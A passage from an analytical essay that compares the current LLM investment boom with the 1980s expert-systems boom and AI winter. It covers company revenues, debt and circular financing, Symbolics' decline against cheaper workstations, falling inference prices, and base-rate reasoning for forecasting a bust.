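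A better test of the third premise would be to follow the same companies for several years after deployment, as Gill did for expert systems. If most companies that had put LLMs into regular use dropped them within five years and didn't replace them with other LLMs, that would show a much stronger resemblance to the 1980s than a high failure rate for pilots can. ChatGPT was four years old in December 2026, so few companies had used an LLM long enough for this test.

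## Revenue, investment and debt

LLM sellers now earn far more from companies and individuals than any seller of expert systems did. People who reject the comparison with the 1980s often cite this revenue as proof that the current boom rests on real demand. But news reports about AI money mix several different amounts, some of which are weak evidence of demand.

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of LLM services in a year and spends $12 billion on staff, computing and other operating costs. Its revenue is $10 billion and its operating loss is $2 billion. Investors then pay it $2 billion for 1% of its shares, which values the company at $200 billion, although nobody has paid that much. A cloud company spends $15 billion on a data centre for the developer to rent. Much of this capital spending becomes revenue for the chipmaker. Adding up every company's revenue would therefore count some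 money more than once.

### What the $1 billion for 1985 measured

Senator puts investment in AI in 1985 at $1 billion, but some histories give that number as the industry's revenue. The figure seems to come from Harvey Newquist's 1994 book *The Brain Makers*. It appears to describe what corporations spent on AI, mostly in their own AI departments, so only the part paid to outside suppliers was revenue.

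Other figures from the period fit this reading. Phillips puts 1985 expert system sales at only $74 million. Wetlaufer (1986), writing for the Associated Press, valued the whole American AI business at $250 million a year. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimated the North American market at about $600 million in 1993. Slightly over $200 million of that went to AI vendors, and most of the rest was work that companies and the military did for themselves. If vendors also received a third of the $1 billion in 1985, they took in about $330 million, which is not far from Wetlaufer's figure for the United States alone.

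The Commerce Department also estimated that 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies were using AI to some degree in 1993, in the middle of the AI winter. Senator cites a similar figure, 78% of organisations, for the present boom. The two figures cover different kinds of organisation, but they suggest that counting users can't distinguish a healthy industry from a struggling one; the amount customers pay is more informative.

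Wetlaufer also reported a forecast by the consultancy Arthur D. Little that the American AI business would reach $126 billion by 2005, which required growth of about 37% a year for two decades. At that rate, the business would have passed $3 billion by 1993, five times the Commerce Department's estimate for North America, even though the department included in-house work.

### How the expert systems companies made and lost money

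Phillips gives these details of the four main shell companies' finances:

| Firm | Sales | Profit or loss | What investors paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | $14 million in 1988 | Lost $10 million in 1988 | $13 a share in 1986, 81 times annualised operating earnings |
| IntelliCorp | $22 million in 1989 | Made almost $1 million in 1989, its last profitable year | About 50 times projected earnings in 1986 |
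| Inference | Mostly consulting from 1988 to 1990 | Consulting made all the profit in those years | About $30 million of venture capital, in at least eight rounds |
| Carnegie Group | 70% from custom applications in 1990 | No profit by 1989 | $2 million from DEC in 1984 for a 10% stake |

Investors bought shares expecting growth that didn't happen. IntelliCorp had never reported a profit when it raised $22.7 million from a second sale of shares in the mid-1980s. In August 1991 another software company agreed to buy it for $34 million, but the deal fell through that November.

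These firms most wanted to sell shells, but Phillips argues that most of the value in an expert system came from the last step, making it work on a real problem. IntelliCorp tried to train its customers to do this, but its own engineers built, or closely helped build, most of the successful systems based on its shell. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge earned half its revenue from services and only a quarter from software.

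Shells were also easy to undercut. IntelliCorp's KEE cost $60,000, and Teknowledge released a simpler shell for personal computers for $12,000. By 1988 VP-Expert sold for $99. NASA, Inference's first customer, wanted a version of the company's shell that ran on personal computers, so it built a clone and licensed it cheaply to industry.

Even Teknowledge had trouble showing what its shell was for. Its standard demonstration chose a wine to go with a meal. *AI memories* reports that its author, who had earned a large bonus for helping Teknowledge raise money, suggested a more serious demonstration, but the company said it lacked the resources.

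Some companies gained a lot from using expert systems. American Express used Inference's shell to build a system that advised on whether to approve credit card purchases, and the productivity savings alone gave it a return of 45–67% a year. *AI memories* recalls a speaker from United Airlines who said in 1984 that a system for pricing flights was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The author thought the speaker had misspoken. If the figure was right, United gained more from a program it had built itself than all expert system vendors took in during 1985. Vendors' revenue can therefore greatly understate what a technology is worth to its users.

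Revenue can also overstate demand. Chuck Williams, a co-founder of Inference, told Phillips that government sponsorship had created an artificial market for shells. By his account, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI, and this money drove the early success of all four companies. Many of their customers were spending government money and stopped buying when the funding ended.

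Applied Expert Systems shows the danger of depending on one customer. Its annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million when Travelers Insurance, which was also an investor, left. In 1985 the firm had agreed to buy 1,000 computers from Xerox for $20 million, more than twice its highest annual revenue. It planned to install many of them in Travelers' offices, so the order also depended on Travelers' plans.

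Sales of AI software kept growing after the boom ended. The Commerce Department found that vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. But over those six years, four publicly traded vendors lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million, or about 22 cents for every dollar of revenue. Dozens of others entered the business and then left it.

### What AI companies earn now

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit.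 Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the dollar increase also fell, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

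OpenAI's position is weaker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, says that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Companies usually annualise revenue by extending a short period's revenue to a full year, so $4 billion in one month becomes $48 billion. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage.

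According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. Landymore gives OpenAI's operating loss for the last quarter as $13.5 billion. If both figures refer to the same quarter, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI still has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and, according to Huxiu, another $40 billion next year. If most of the $130 billion is available to spend, it would last about three years at this rate. For now, a stall in revenue therefore threatens OpenAI's valuation more than its survival.

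Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, is earning the largest profits. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. About 93% of the revenue came from data centres. Most of this revenue is other companies' capital spending, so it reflects how much they expect to earn from AI rather than how much they have earned. The workstation maker Symbolics was in a similar position in 1985, when it had $69 million in sales and said most of its customers were still developing their systems.

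A comparison with the 1980s should therefore set spending against spending and sales against sales. For spending, the calculation goes like this:

1. US consumer prices in late 2026 are about 3.1 times their 1985 level.
2. The $1 billion that corporations spent on AI in 1985 is therefore worth about $3.1 billion now.
3. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are due to make about $755 billion of capital expenditure in 2026.
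4. Dividing $755 billion by $3.1 billion gives a ratio of about 240.

The two amounts still cover different kinds of spending, since the 1985 figure is mostly for in-house projects and the 2026 figure is for buildings and equipment, some of them unrelated to AI. The table repeats the calculation for sales, using four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as the company's annual rate.

| | 1985 dollars | 2026 dollars | Anthropic's annual rate of $68 billion, as a multiple |
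|---|---|---|---|
| US AI sales | $250 million | $775 million | About 90 |
| Expert system sales | $74 million | $230 million | About 300 |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes about 30 hours to bring in as much revenue as the whole expert systems market did in 1985. This is strong evidence against LLMs falling into disuse as expert systems did, because customers who found them useless would have little reason to keep paying.

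### How a company with growing revenue can lose its value

Revenue doesn't prevent a fall in share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect. A company can grow quickly without meeting those expectations.

Suppose a developer with revenue of $50 billion expects $100 billion next year and signs contracts that commit it to $80 billion of costs. If revenue rises by only 50%, to $75 billion, the developer loses $5 billion instead of making $20 billion. Its shareholders lose a lot of money even though its customers may be satisfied.

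Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments of this kind, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, whereas Applied Expert Systems' order from Xerox was a little over twice that company's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments is not included in the total.

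The payments are spread over a long period, and Anthropic expects its long-term contracts to be much cheaper than the short-term computing it buys now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised about $81 billion more by selling shares in November. But the contracts make sense only if its revenue keeps growing for years. At the offer price, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue, and by early December the shares had risen 45%.

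### Debt, and suppliers who fund their customers

The 1980s firms raised their money mainly by selling shares. The four companies that sold expert system shells had raised $72 million between them by 1986, and when they did badly, their shareholders bore most of the loss. The generative AI boom depends much more on borrowing, so the expert systems collapse is a poor guide to what would happen if the present boom failed.

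*I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) compares the generative AI boom with American railways. Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of railway construction in the late 19th century. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a line to the Pacific but found only $14 million, so he began lending the railway his depositors' money. His bank closed in September 1873. Within two years, American railways had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds, although the railways survived and later expanded.

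Ahamed argues that AI looked safer while large technology companies paid for data centres out of profits. More of the money now comes from bonds, private credit funds (which lend investors' money outside the banking system) and special purpose vehicles. A special purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own an asset such as a data centre and borrow against it. Its debts may not appear in the accounts of the technology company that uses the data centre, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who would bear a loss.

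He wrote in June 2026 that one of the original AI start-ups might run out of money before meeting its investment goals. Anthropic's record share sale five months later showed that investors were still willing to pay for growth. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and, by Huxiu's account, had raised only about $11 billion by early November.

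Another concern is that suppliers are funding their own customers. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it all on that chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker gets its money back as revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

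It can be sensible for a chipmaker to invest in an AI developer that buys its chips. The chipmaker receives shares, and both companies do well if the developer uses the chips to earn money from outside customers. But these deals make the chipmaker's sales a misleading measure of demand, and if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and its shares in the developer become worthless.

In the 1980s, by contrast, investment usually went from customers to suppliers. General Motors and Procter & Gamble bought stakes in Teknowledge. Ford signed an agreement with Carnegie Group and Inference, worth $14 million according to Wetlaufer, that covered programs to approve credit applications and diagnose faulty brakes. Phillips says Ford invested about that much in each firm, but elsewhere puts its investment in Carnegie at $6.5 million, which fits Wetlaufer's account better. These investors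 had a use for the software, but Phillips thinks depending on such large partners made it hard for Carnegie to develop products for anyone else.

The Bank of England warned about debt and circular finance in late November 2026. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread to others, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, equal to about 40% of the five large technology companies' planned capital spending. The two groups of companies may not match exactly, and some of the borrowed money may not go into data centres.

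### The share falls of autumn 2026

Investors were already nervous by then. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that this left it about 12% below its October record. A Reuters report on that day's trading attributed the fall to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, but also mentioned the Democrats' midterm election victory, which investors thought might slow data centre construction. Over October and November, an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value.

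Midway through this fall in the sector's share prices, Nvidia announced that its revenue had doubled. High revenue evidently did not protect share prices, even for a few weeks.

Share prices fell again on 4 December after the news about OpenAI's revenue. Zhuo and Chen (2026) report in *“钱”途未卜？* that Nvidia fell 7.8% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, along with shares in energy companies and data centre contractors. They also mention a hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive, so the OpenAI news was not the only cause. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was down 12% during the day. OpenAI was still trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

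These losses are large for chipmakers but have lasted only about two months, so it is too early to call them a market fall. Anthropic's shares barely moved on 4 December. Investors seem to have lost less confidence in AI as a whole than in OpenAI and the companies that depend on it.

### How much growth the spending requires

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work out what the five large technology companies must believe for their capital spending to make sense. That spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will reach $1,090 billion in 2027, a year for which none of the companies has given formal guidance. The 2026 total of $755 billion equals about 2.4% of US economic output, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications at the peak of its boom in the late 1990s.

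Their model assumes that a company adds equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its cost. Leaving aside the chance of future jumps in productivity, the condition is

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

Here K is the amount of equipment, z is productivity, α measures how much output depends on equipment, r is the return investors require, and δ is the share of its value that the equipment loses each year. If r, δ and α don't change, z/K can't change either. A company that wants 2.7 times as much equipment must therefore expect productivity to be 2.7 times as high.

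That is roughly the jump that Wachter and Wachter infer for the AI sector from the spending planned through 2027. That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. Further jumps could raise this to as much as 58 points, but they give each further jump only an even chance of happening in either of two years. They also warn that the five companies "risk bankruptcy" unless expected profits grow in line with spending. Bankruptcy seems unlikely for the most profitable, such as Microsoft and Alphabet. Oracle is more exposed, and Ahamed says its finances are already under pressure.

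The model works backwards from spending to beliefs, so it can't show that the beliefs are correct. Its assumption that each investment at least breaks even may also fail when companies race for the same market. Suppose five companies each spend $150 billion competing for a market worth $500 billion to a single winner. If each thinks it has a one-in-three chance, the bet looks worth about $167 billion. But five companies can't all have a one-in-three chance of winning, and together they have spent $750 billion on a $500 billion prize. Ahamed thinks something like this is happening, and that companies know they are overinvesting as a group but are unwilling to drop out.

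Warren and Gildea (2026) give a more reassuring estimate, based on what data centres already earn. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, an analysis for the newsletter Exponential View, they calculate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They contrast this with past busts, in which companies built capacity before they had customers paying for it.

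The 143% may make the industry look slightly stronger than it is. If infrastructure revenue includes what AI developers pay for computing, as its name suggests, some of it comes from the developers' investors. OpenAI's payments to its suppliers count in full even though its customers cover less than half its costs. Anthropic's payments are better evidence of demand because its revenue nearly covers its costs.

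The estimate also includes only the data centres already running. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years, which would multiply revenue by about 2.7 over that period. Growth of 40% a year would cover only about 73% of the cost, and growth of 20% a year would cover 54%.

Growth of 64% a year is about 13% a quarter. Anthropic grew more than three times that fast in its slower third quarter, while OpenAI's annualised revenue has been flat for two months. The outcome for the data centres' owners therefore depends partly on whether the growth OpenAI has lost is going to its competitors, who also rent computing power, or isn't happening. Google's latest model has been gaining users, which suggests that competitors are getting at least some of it.

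The estimate for Amazon's 2027 spending rests partly on large computing contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, so trouble at either developer would quickly affect the companies building for it. Those companies could limit their losses because, as Warren and Gildea point out, they can still cut orders for chips that suppliers haven't delivered. That would lower the growth they need, but it would also reduce Nvidia's future revenue, which its share price already reflects.

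## Falling costs and specialised hardware

People who reject the comparison with the 1980s also point out that LLMs keep getting cheaper, so a customer who can't justify the price this year may be able to next year. But computing got much cheaper in the 1980s too, and that helped ruin the companies that sold specialised AI machines.

### What a Lisp machine did better

Researchers at MIT's AI laboratory began building the first Lisp machine in 1974 because their DEC PDP-10 computers ran Lisp poorly. Several people shared each PDP-10, and a Lisp program could use only about 262,000 memory locations. A large expert system could need many times that.

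Lisp also made extra work for an ordinary processor. In many languages the programmer declares in advance whether a variable will hold a number or a piece of text. A Lisp variable can hold anything, so before adding two values the computer has to check that both are numbers, and an ordinary computer needed extra instructions for every check. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT course paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes how specialised hardware solved this. Each 32-bit chunk of data contained 28 bits of content and a 4-bit tag giving its type, and the processor itself read the tag.

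Lisp programs also constantly create lists and then stop using them, so the computer has to find and reuse the memory they occupied. On most systems this made programs pause. Lisp machines had special instructions for reclaiming the memory.

Lisp machines were also pleasant to program. Each served one person at a time and had windows and a mouse, while most serious users still shared a computer through a text terminal. A programmer could stop a running program, correct a mistake and resume it. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, claimed that a Lisp developer was ten times as productive on a Lisp machine. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he also conceded that a well-written database would run faster on DEC's VAX.

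### How Symbolics lost its market

Symbolics started in 1980, and its founders included several of the MIT laboratory's programmers. Phillips reports that by 1986 it had 58% of a $200 million market for Lisp machines. Figures from Graylin and colleagues show that its revenue then fell quickly.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
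| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Customers were switching to workstations, powerful single-user computers from companies such as Sun and Apollo. Weinreb, one of Symbolics' founders, explains why in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Programmers found new ways to run Lisp on ordinary processors, with results slightly worse than on a Lisp machine but "good enough for most purposes". Workstation makers could also use processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM, which kept getting faster and cheaper, while Symbolics designed its own.

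Suppose a specialised machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months. If the specialised machine doesn't improve, its lead disappears in about three and a half years. Symbolics did improve its machines, but one new series was about a year late and the next about two years late. During a two-year delay, ordinary processors improving at the assumed rate would become two and a half times as fast.

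In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Sun's machines started at $14,000 and ran Lisp well enough for development. By then Symbolics had cut the price of its machine from $140,000 to $40,000 over six years.

Price can't be the whole explanation. Xerox sold Lisp machines for $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985 and did no better. It moved the business into a separate company in 1988 and closed that company a year later. A workstation could also run a growing range of other software, so a customer could spread its cost over several uses. Few software companies wanted to write a product that needed a special machine.

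Symbolics had other problems too. Many of its customers depended on DARPA grants, which shrank in the late 1980s. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Customers who wanted only its software had to buy the machine as well. Arguments among its managers ended with both Noftsker and the company's president leaving. But Tom Knight, who designed much of the original machine, told Phillips that Symbolics would probably have struggled even with better management.

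Symbolics tried selling its processor on boards that plugged into Macintosh and Sun computers. In July 1991 one of its employees insisted in *The Lisp Machine* that rumours of the Lisp machine's death were "greatly exaggerated" (Withington, 1991). The company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993. Huxiu reports that its assets sold for about $535,000 in 1995 and that shareholders got nothing. By 1999 its software ran on an ordinary DEC computer about as fast as it ever had on Symbolics' own chips.

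### Palladian's $136,000 program

Cheaper computers also hurt companies that had written software for Lisp machines. One was Palladian, which Phil Cooper founded in 1984. In 1987 it released the Operations Advisor, a program for planning manufacturing, at $136,000 a copy. The program sold poorly, and later that year Palladian sold the whole product to the Carnegie Group for $30,000.

Carnegie moved the program to the PC and renamed it Operations Planner. By 1990 it cost $4,000, 97% less than the original. Some of that drop may reflect changes to the product, since Carnegie couldn't get the original to work as it was. But a factory could now try the program without buying a specialised computer. Carnegie had to sell 34 copies to bring in as much as Palladian had charged for one.

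Cooper later said that Palladian had been too slow to leave Lisp and Symbolics machines, although he thought they were the best option when he started. The company moved its financial program to Apollo workstations in March 1987 but closed two years later.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

LLM sellers usually charge businesses by the token, which is a word or part of a word. To see whether LLMs are getting cheaper, researchers choose a test score and track the lowest price per token among models that reach it.

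*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the drop varied a lot by type of task. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, by the venture capital firm Wing, gives two longer series. A million tokens at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, cost $60 in November 2021 and 6 cents by late 2024. The price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen about 300-fold since March 2023.

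These declines are much faster than those of the 1980s. Symbolics' price cut averaged about 19% a year, while a thousandfold drop in three years is 90% a year. The Symbolics figure slightly understates the decline because its machines also improved, so the price of a fixed level of performance fell faster than the price of a machine.

Some of the drop in LLM prices may come from thinner profit margins rather than cheaper computing. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* finds that prices fell much less for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, than for all models. It suggests that cheap open models forced companies to charge less for later proprietary ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the best models are now closer in ability and that competition is shifting towards cost and reliability.

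### The cost of a whole task

A customer pays for tokens but wants finished tasks, and newer models often use far more tokens per task. They write out long chains of reasoning, and agents may read dozens of files before they change one. Here is an invented example in which the price per token falls by 80% and a task uses ten times as many tokens:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
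| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 |
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per task | 5 cents | 10 cents |

If the price per token falls to one-fifth but a task uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. It may still be better value. If last year's model cost 5 cents per attempt and succeeded one time in five, and this year's costs 10 cents and succeeds nine times in ten, the average cost of a success falls from 25 cents to about 11, provided that failures are easy to spot and the customer can try again.

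The amount of reasoning a model does affects how much energy it uses. According to estimates in the Stanford HAI report, GPT-5 uses 8.4 watt-hours on a medium-length request at its low reasoning setting and 21.9 watt-hours at its high setting.

So far, longer answers don't seem to have cancelled out the price cuts for a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI checked this by comparing the price per token with the cost of running a whole test. In the comparison with the widest gap of the six, quoted by the blog Simian Words, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the test still fell 200-fold.

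The philosopher Toby Ord worries that recent progress depends on using more computing power per answer. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed that it does but replied that Ord underestimated how fast costs fall. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Denain estimates that the cost of any given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

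However, many customers don't stay at a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models. Some list prices have risen too. In May 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that Google's prices were tripling each year and that the price of OpenAI's flagship was rising again after a fall. Anthropic's prices had stayed level or, for its most powerful models, dropped.

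A company that uses an LLM to sort emails can expect its costs to fall if it switches to cheaper models as they appear. A company that always wants the best programming agent may pay more every year. The prediction that LLM systems will cost more to run than buyers expect is much more plausible for the second company.

### Nvidia's chips and Lisp machines

Nvidia's chips are today's closest equivalent to Lisp machines, since most LLMs run on them. The two businesses differ a great deal, though.

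| | Lisp machines | Nvidia's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What they are good at | Running and developing Lisp programs | Neural networks of all kinds, graphics, scientific computing |
| Size of market | $200 million in 1986, or about $600 million in today's money | Over $100 billion of revenue a quarter |
| Number in use | About 7,000 machines in 1988 | The equivalent of more than 10 million H100s, a chip from 2022, at the end of 2025 |
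| Main rivals | Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers | Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which all have a smaller share |

In the 1980s, cheap general-purpose computers had a bigger market than specialised hardware, and sales in that market paid for their improvement, whereas now Nvidia's specialised hardware has the bigger market.

Nvidia's rivals also lack Sun's access to processors that chipmakers were already producing cheaply for many other customers. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. Nvidia can also afford to absorb a competitor. Huxiu reports that Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hire its key staff, whereas Symbolics raised little more than $70 million from investors in total.

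Nvidia's chips have many uses, but this protects the company less than the table suggests. Nearly all its revenue comes from data centres, so if demand for AI fell sharply, games and scientific computing could replace only a small part of the lost revenue. Its biggest customers are also some of its rivals. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and a chip slightly worse than Nvidia's can still save them money if it costs much less.

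Nvidia's shareholders can also lose money without a rival overtaking the company. According to Huxiu, Nvidia's market value fell 46% in seven weeks in autumn 2026, even though its revenue was growing.

### Who could play the workstation's part

Symbolics failed because Sun's machines were good enough and much cheaper. Several products could undercut today's sellers in the same way, but each would hurt different companies.

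| Cheaper substitute | Who would lose | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies' AI chips | Nvidia | Cloud companies and LLM developers |
| Open-weight models in data centres | Developers that sell access to their own models | Customers, and cloud companies that run the open models |
| Models on a customer's own computer | Those developers and the owners of data centres | Customers and makers of personal computers |

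Open-weight models are the closest match to the cheaper general-purpose computers that displaced Lisp machines. A company can often replace one LLM with another by changing a few settings and rerunning its tests, which is much easier than moving a program off a Lisp machine. Epoch AI finds that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. It concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage at a fixed level of ability.

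Suppose a heating company pays for an LLM that turns engineers' notes into service reports. If the reports are already good enough, the company could probably switch within a year or so to a free model running on an office computer, and pay only for the computer, the electricity and someone to maintain it.

Test scores may make small models look closer to large ones in ability than they are. Stanford HAI says that Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several tests. But on the mathematics competition it gives as an example, an Olmo 3 model scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%. The gap could be larger on tasks that take an agent many hours.

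How much this threatens developers depends on whether customers' needs keep growing. Most Lisp programmers' needs were fairly fixed, and once a workstation met them, a better Lisp machine was worth little extra. If most companies want an LLM only for emails and reports, developers can charge a high price for perhaps a year after each advance. If companies keep finding harder work to hand over, the best model will remain worth paying for. Google's rising prices suggest that many customers still want more than last year's model could do.

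### What cheaper AI does for users and sellers

Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI gave American consumers a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $112 billion the year before. The surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, and most of these tools are free or nearly free. Such estimates are rough, but a surplus this large makes it unlikely that people will stop using LLMs because of the cost.

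Low prices help only if price was the obstacle, however, which it wasn't for the cheap expert system shells of the late 1980s.

How a price cut affects a developer's revenue depends on how much more customers buy. A developer that cuts its price by 80% has to sell five times as many tokens to keep the same revenue. In the example above, customers use ten times as many tokens per task, so the customer's bill and the developer's revenue per task both double. Longer answers annoy customers, but they have probably kept developers' revenue from falling with their prices.

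Symbolics had no such protection. A programmer needs only one workstation, however cheap it gets, and Phillips writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Demand for LLMs has been far more elastic, so customers buy much more when prices fall. Wing finds that the businesses supplying AI had record revenue in 2026 even though the price of a fixed level of ability had fallen about tenfold a year.

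As token prices fall, token use has to keep growing or revenue will shrink. Companies that borrowed to build data centres are especially exposed, because their loan payments stay the same when prices fall. Their older chips also have to compete with newer ones that produce the same tokens for less.

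## Which similarities help a forecast

Booms that share many features can still end differently, so a similarity helps a forecast only if it has been more common before one kind of ending than before another. The AI conferences of the mid-1980s began to feel like trade shows, for example, but so do conferences in industries that go on to prosper.

### From an analogy to a probability

Turning a historical analogy into a forecast takes three steps:

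1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar to the present one.
2. Find the base rate, the share of those cases that had the outcome in question.
3. Adjust the base rate for particular signs, using likelihood ratios. A sign's likelihood ratio is how much more often it appears before the outcome than before its opposite.

Suppose there have been 200 booms and 150 of them ended in a bust, a base rate of 75%. Suppose also that 90% of the booms that ended in a bust had excited press coverage, as did 80% of the others (these percentages are invented). Then 175 booms had excited coverage, and 135 of those, or 77%, ended in a bust. Seeing excited coverage therefore raises the forecast chance of a bust by only two percentage points, because it was almost as common in the booms that didn't end in one.

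The absence of a sign can matter more. Suppose 150 of 200 past booms ended in a bust, and companies built far ahead of demand in 60% of those but in only 20% of the other booms. If companies haven't done so this time, the comparable cases are the 60 busts and 40 other booms without that sign, and the chance of a bust falls from 75% to 60%.

The same calculations are quicker with odds, because a forecaster can multiply them by the likelihood ratio. Excited coverage has a ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, which raises odds of 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. The absence of overbuilding has a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5, which lowers odds of 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by both ratios gives odds of about 1.7 to 1, or a probability of about 63%.

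Multiplying several ratios works only if the signs are separate pieces of evidence, and in a boom they usually overlap. Suppose high share prices, record investment and alarmed press coverage are each twice as common before a bust. Multiplying all three ratios would raise the odds of a bust from 3:1 to 24:1, a 96% chance. But companies with expensive shares can raise money for investment more easily, and journalists write about both. If the three signs always appear together, they count as only one, and the odds rise to 6:1, an 86% chance.

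This makes it hard to interpret lists of warning signs. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, reports that three of Deutsche Bank's five market signals pointed to a higher risk of a crash in AI shares at the start of December 2026, though the bank saw no cause for panic. To estimate the probability of a crash from these signals, a forecaster would need to know how often three had appeared without a crash and how closely they tend to move together.

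### How much one case can tell

The AI winter of the late 1980s is the only one that everyone agrees on. Popular histories often add another in the 1970s, but Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that it "never happened", which would leave forecasters with only one past case to compare.

A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little one case can establish. If an outcome occurred in s of n cases, the formula estimates its chance of occurring in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. Under that assumption, each range in the last column of the table has a 90% chance of containing the true rate.

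| Cases | With the outcome | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1980s boom | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22% to 97% |
| The 1980s boom and an earlier one that ended in a 1970s winter | 2 of 2 | 75% | 37% to 98% |
| The 1980s boom and the 2010s boom, which no winter followed | 1 of 2 | 50% | 14% to 86% |
| The 200 booms in the example above | 150 of 200 | 75% | 70% to 80% |

A forecaster who uses only the 1980s as a precedent could defend almost any estimate. Whether the 1970s and 2010s count as precedents also makes a large difference to the forecast. Historians can't settle that with more data because it depends on how they define a boom and a winter.

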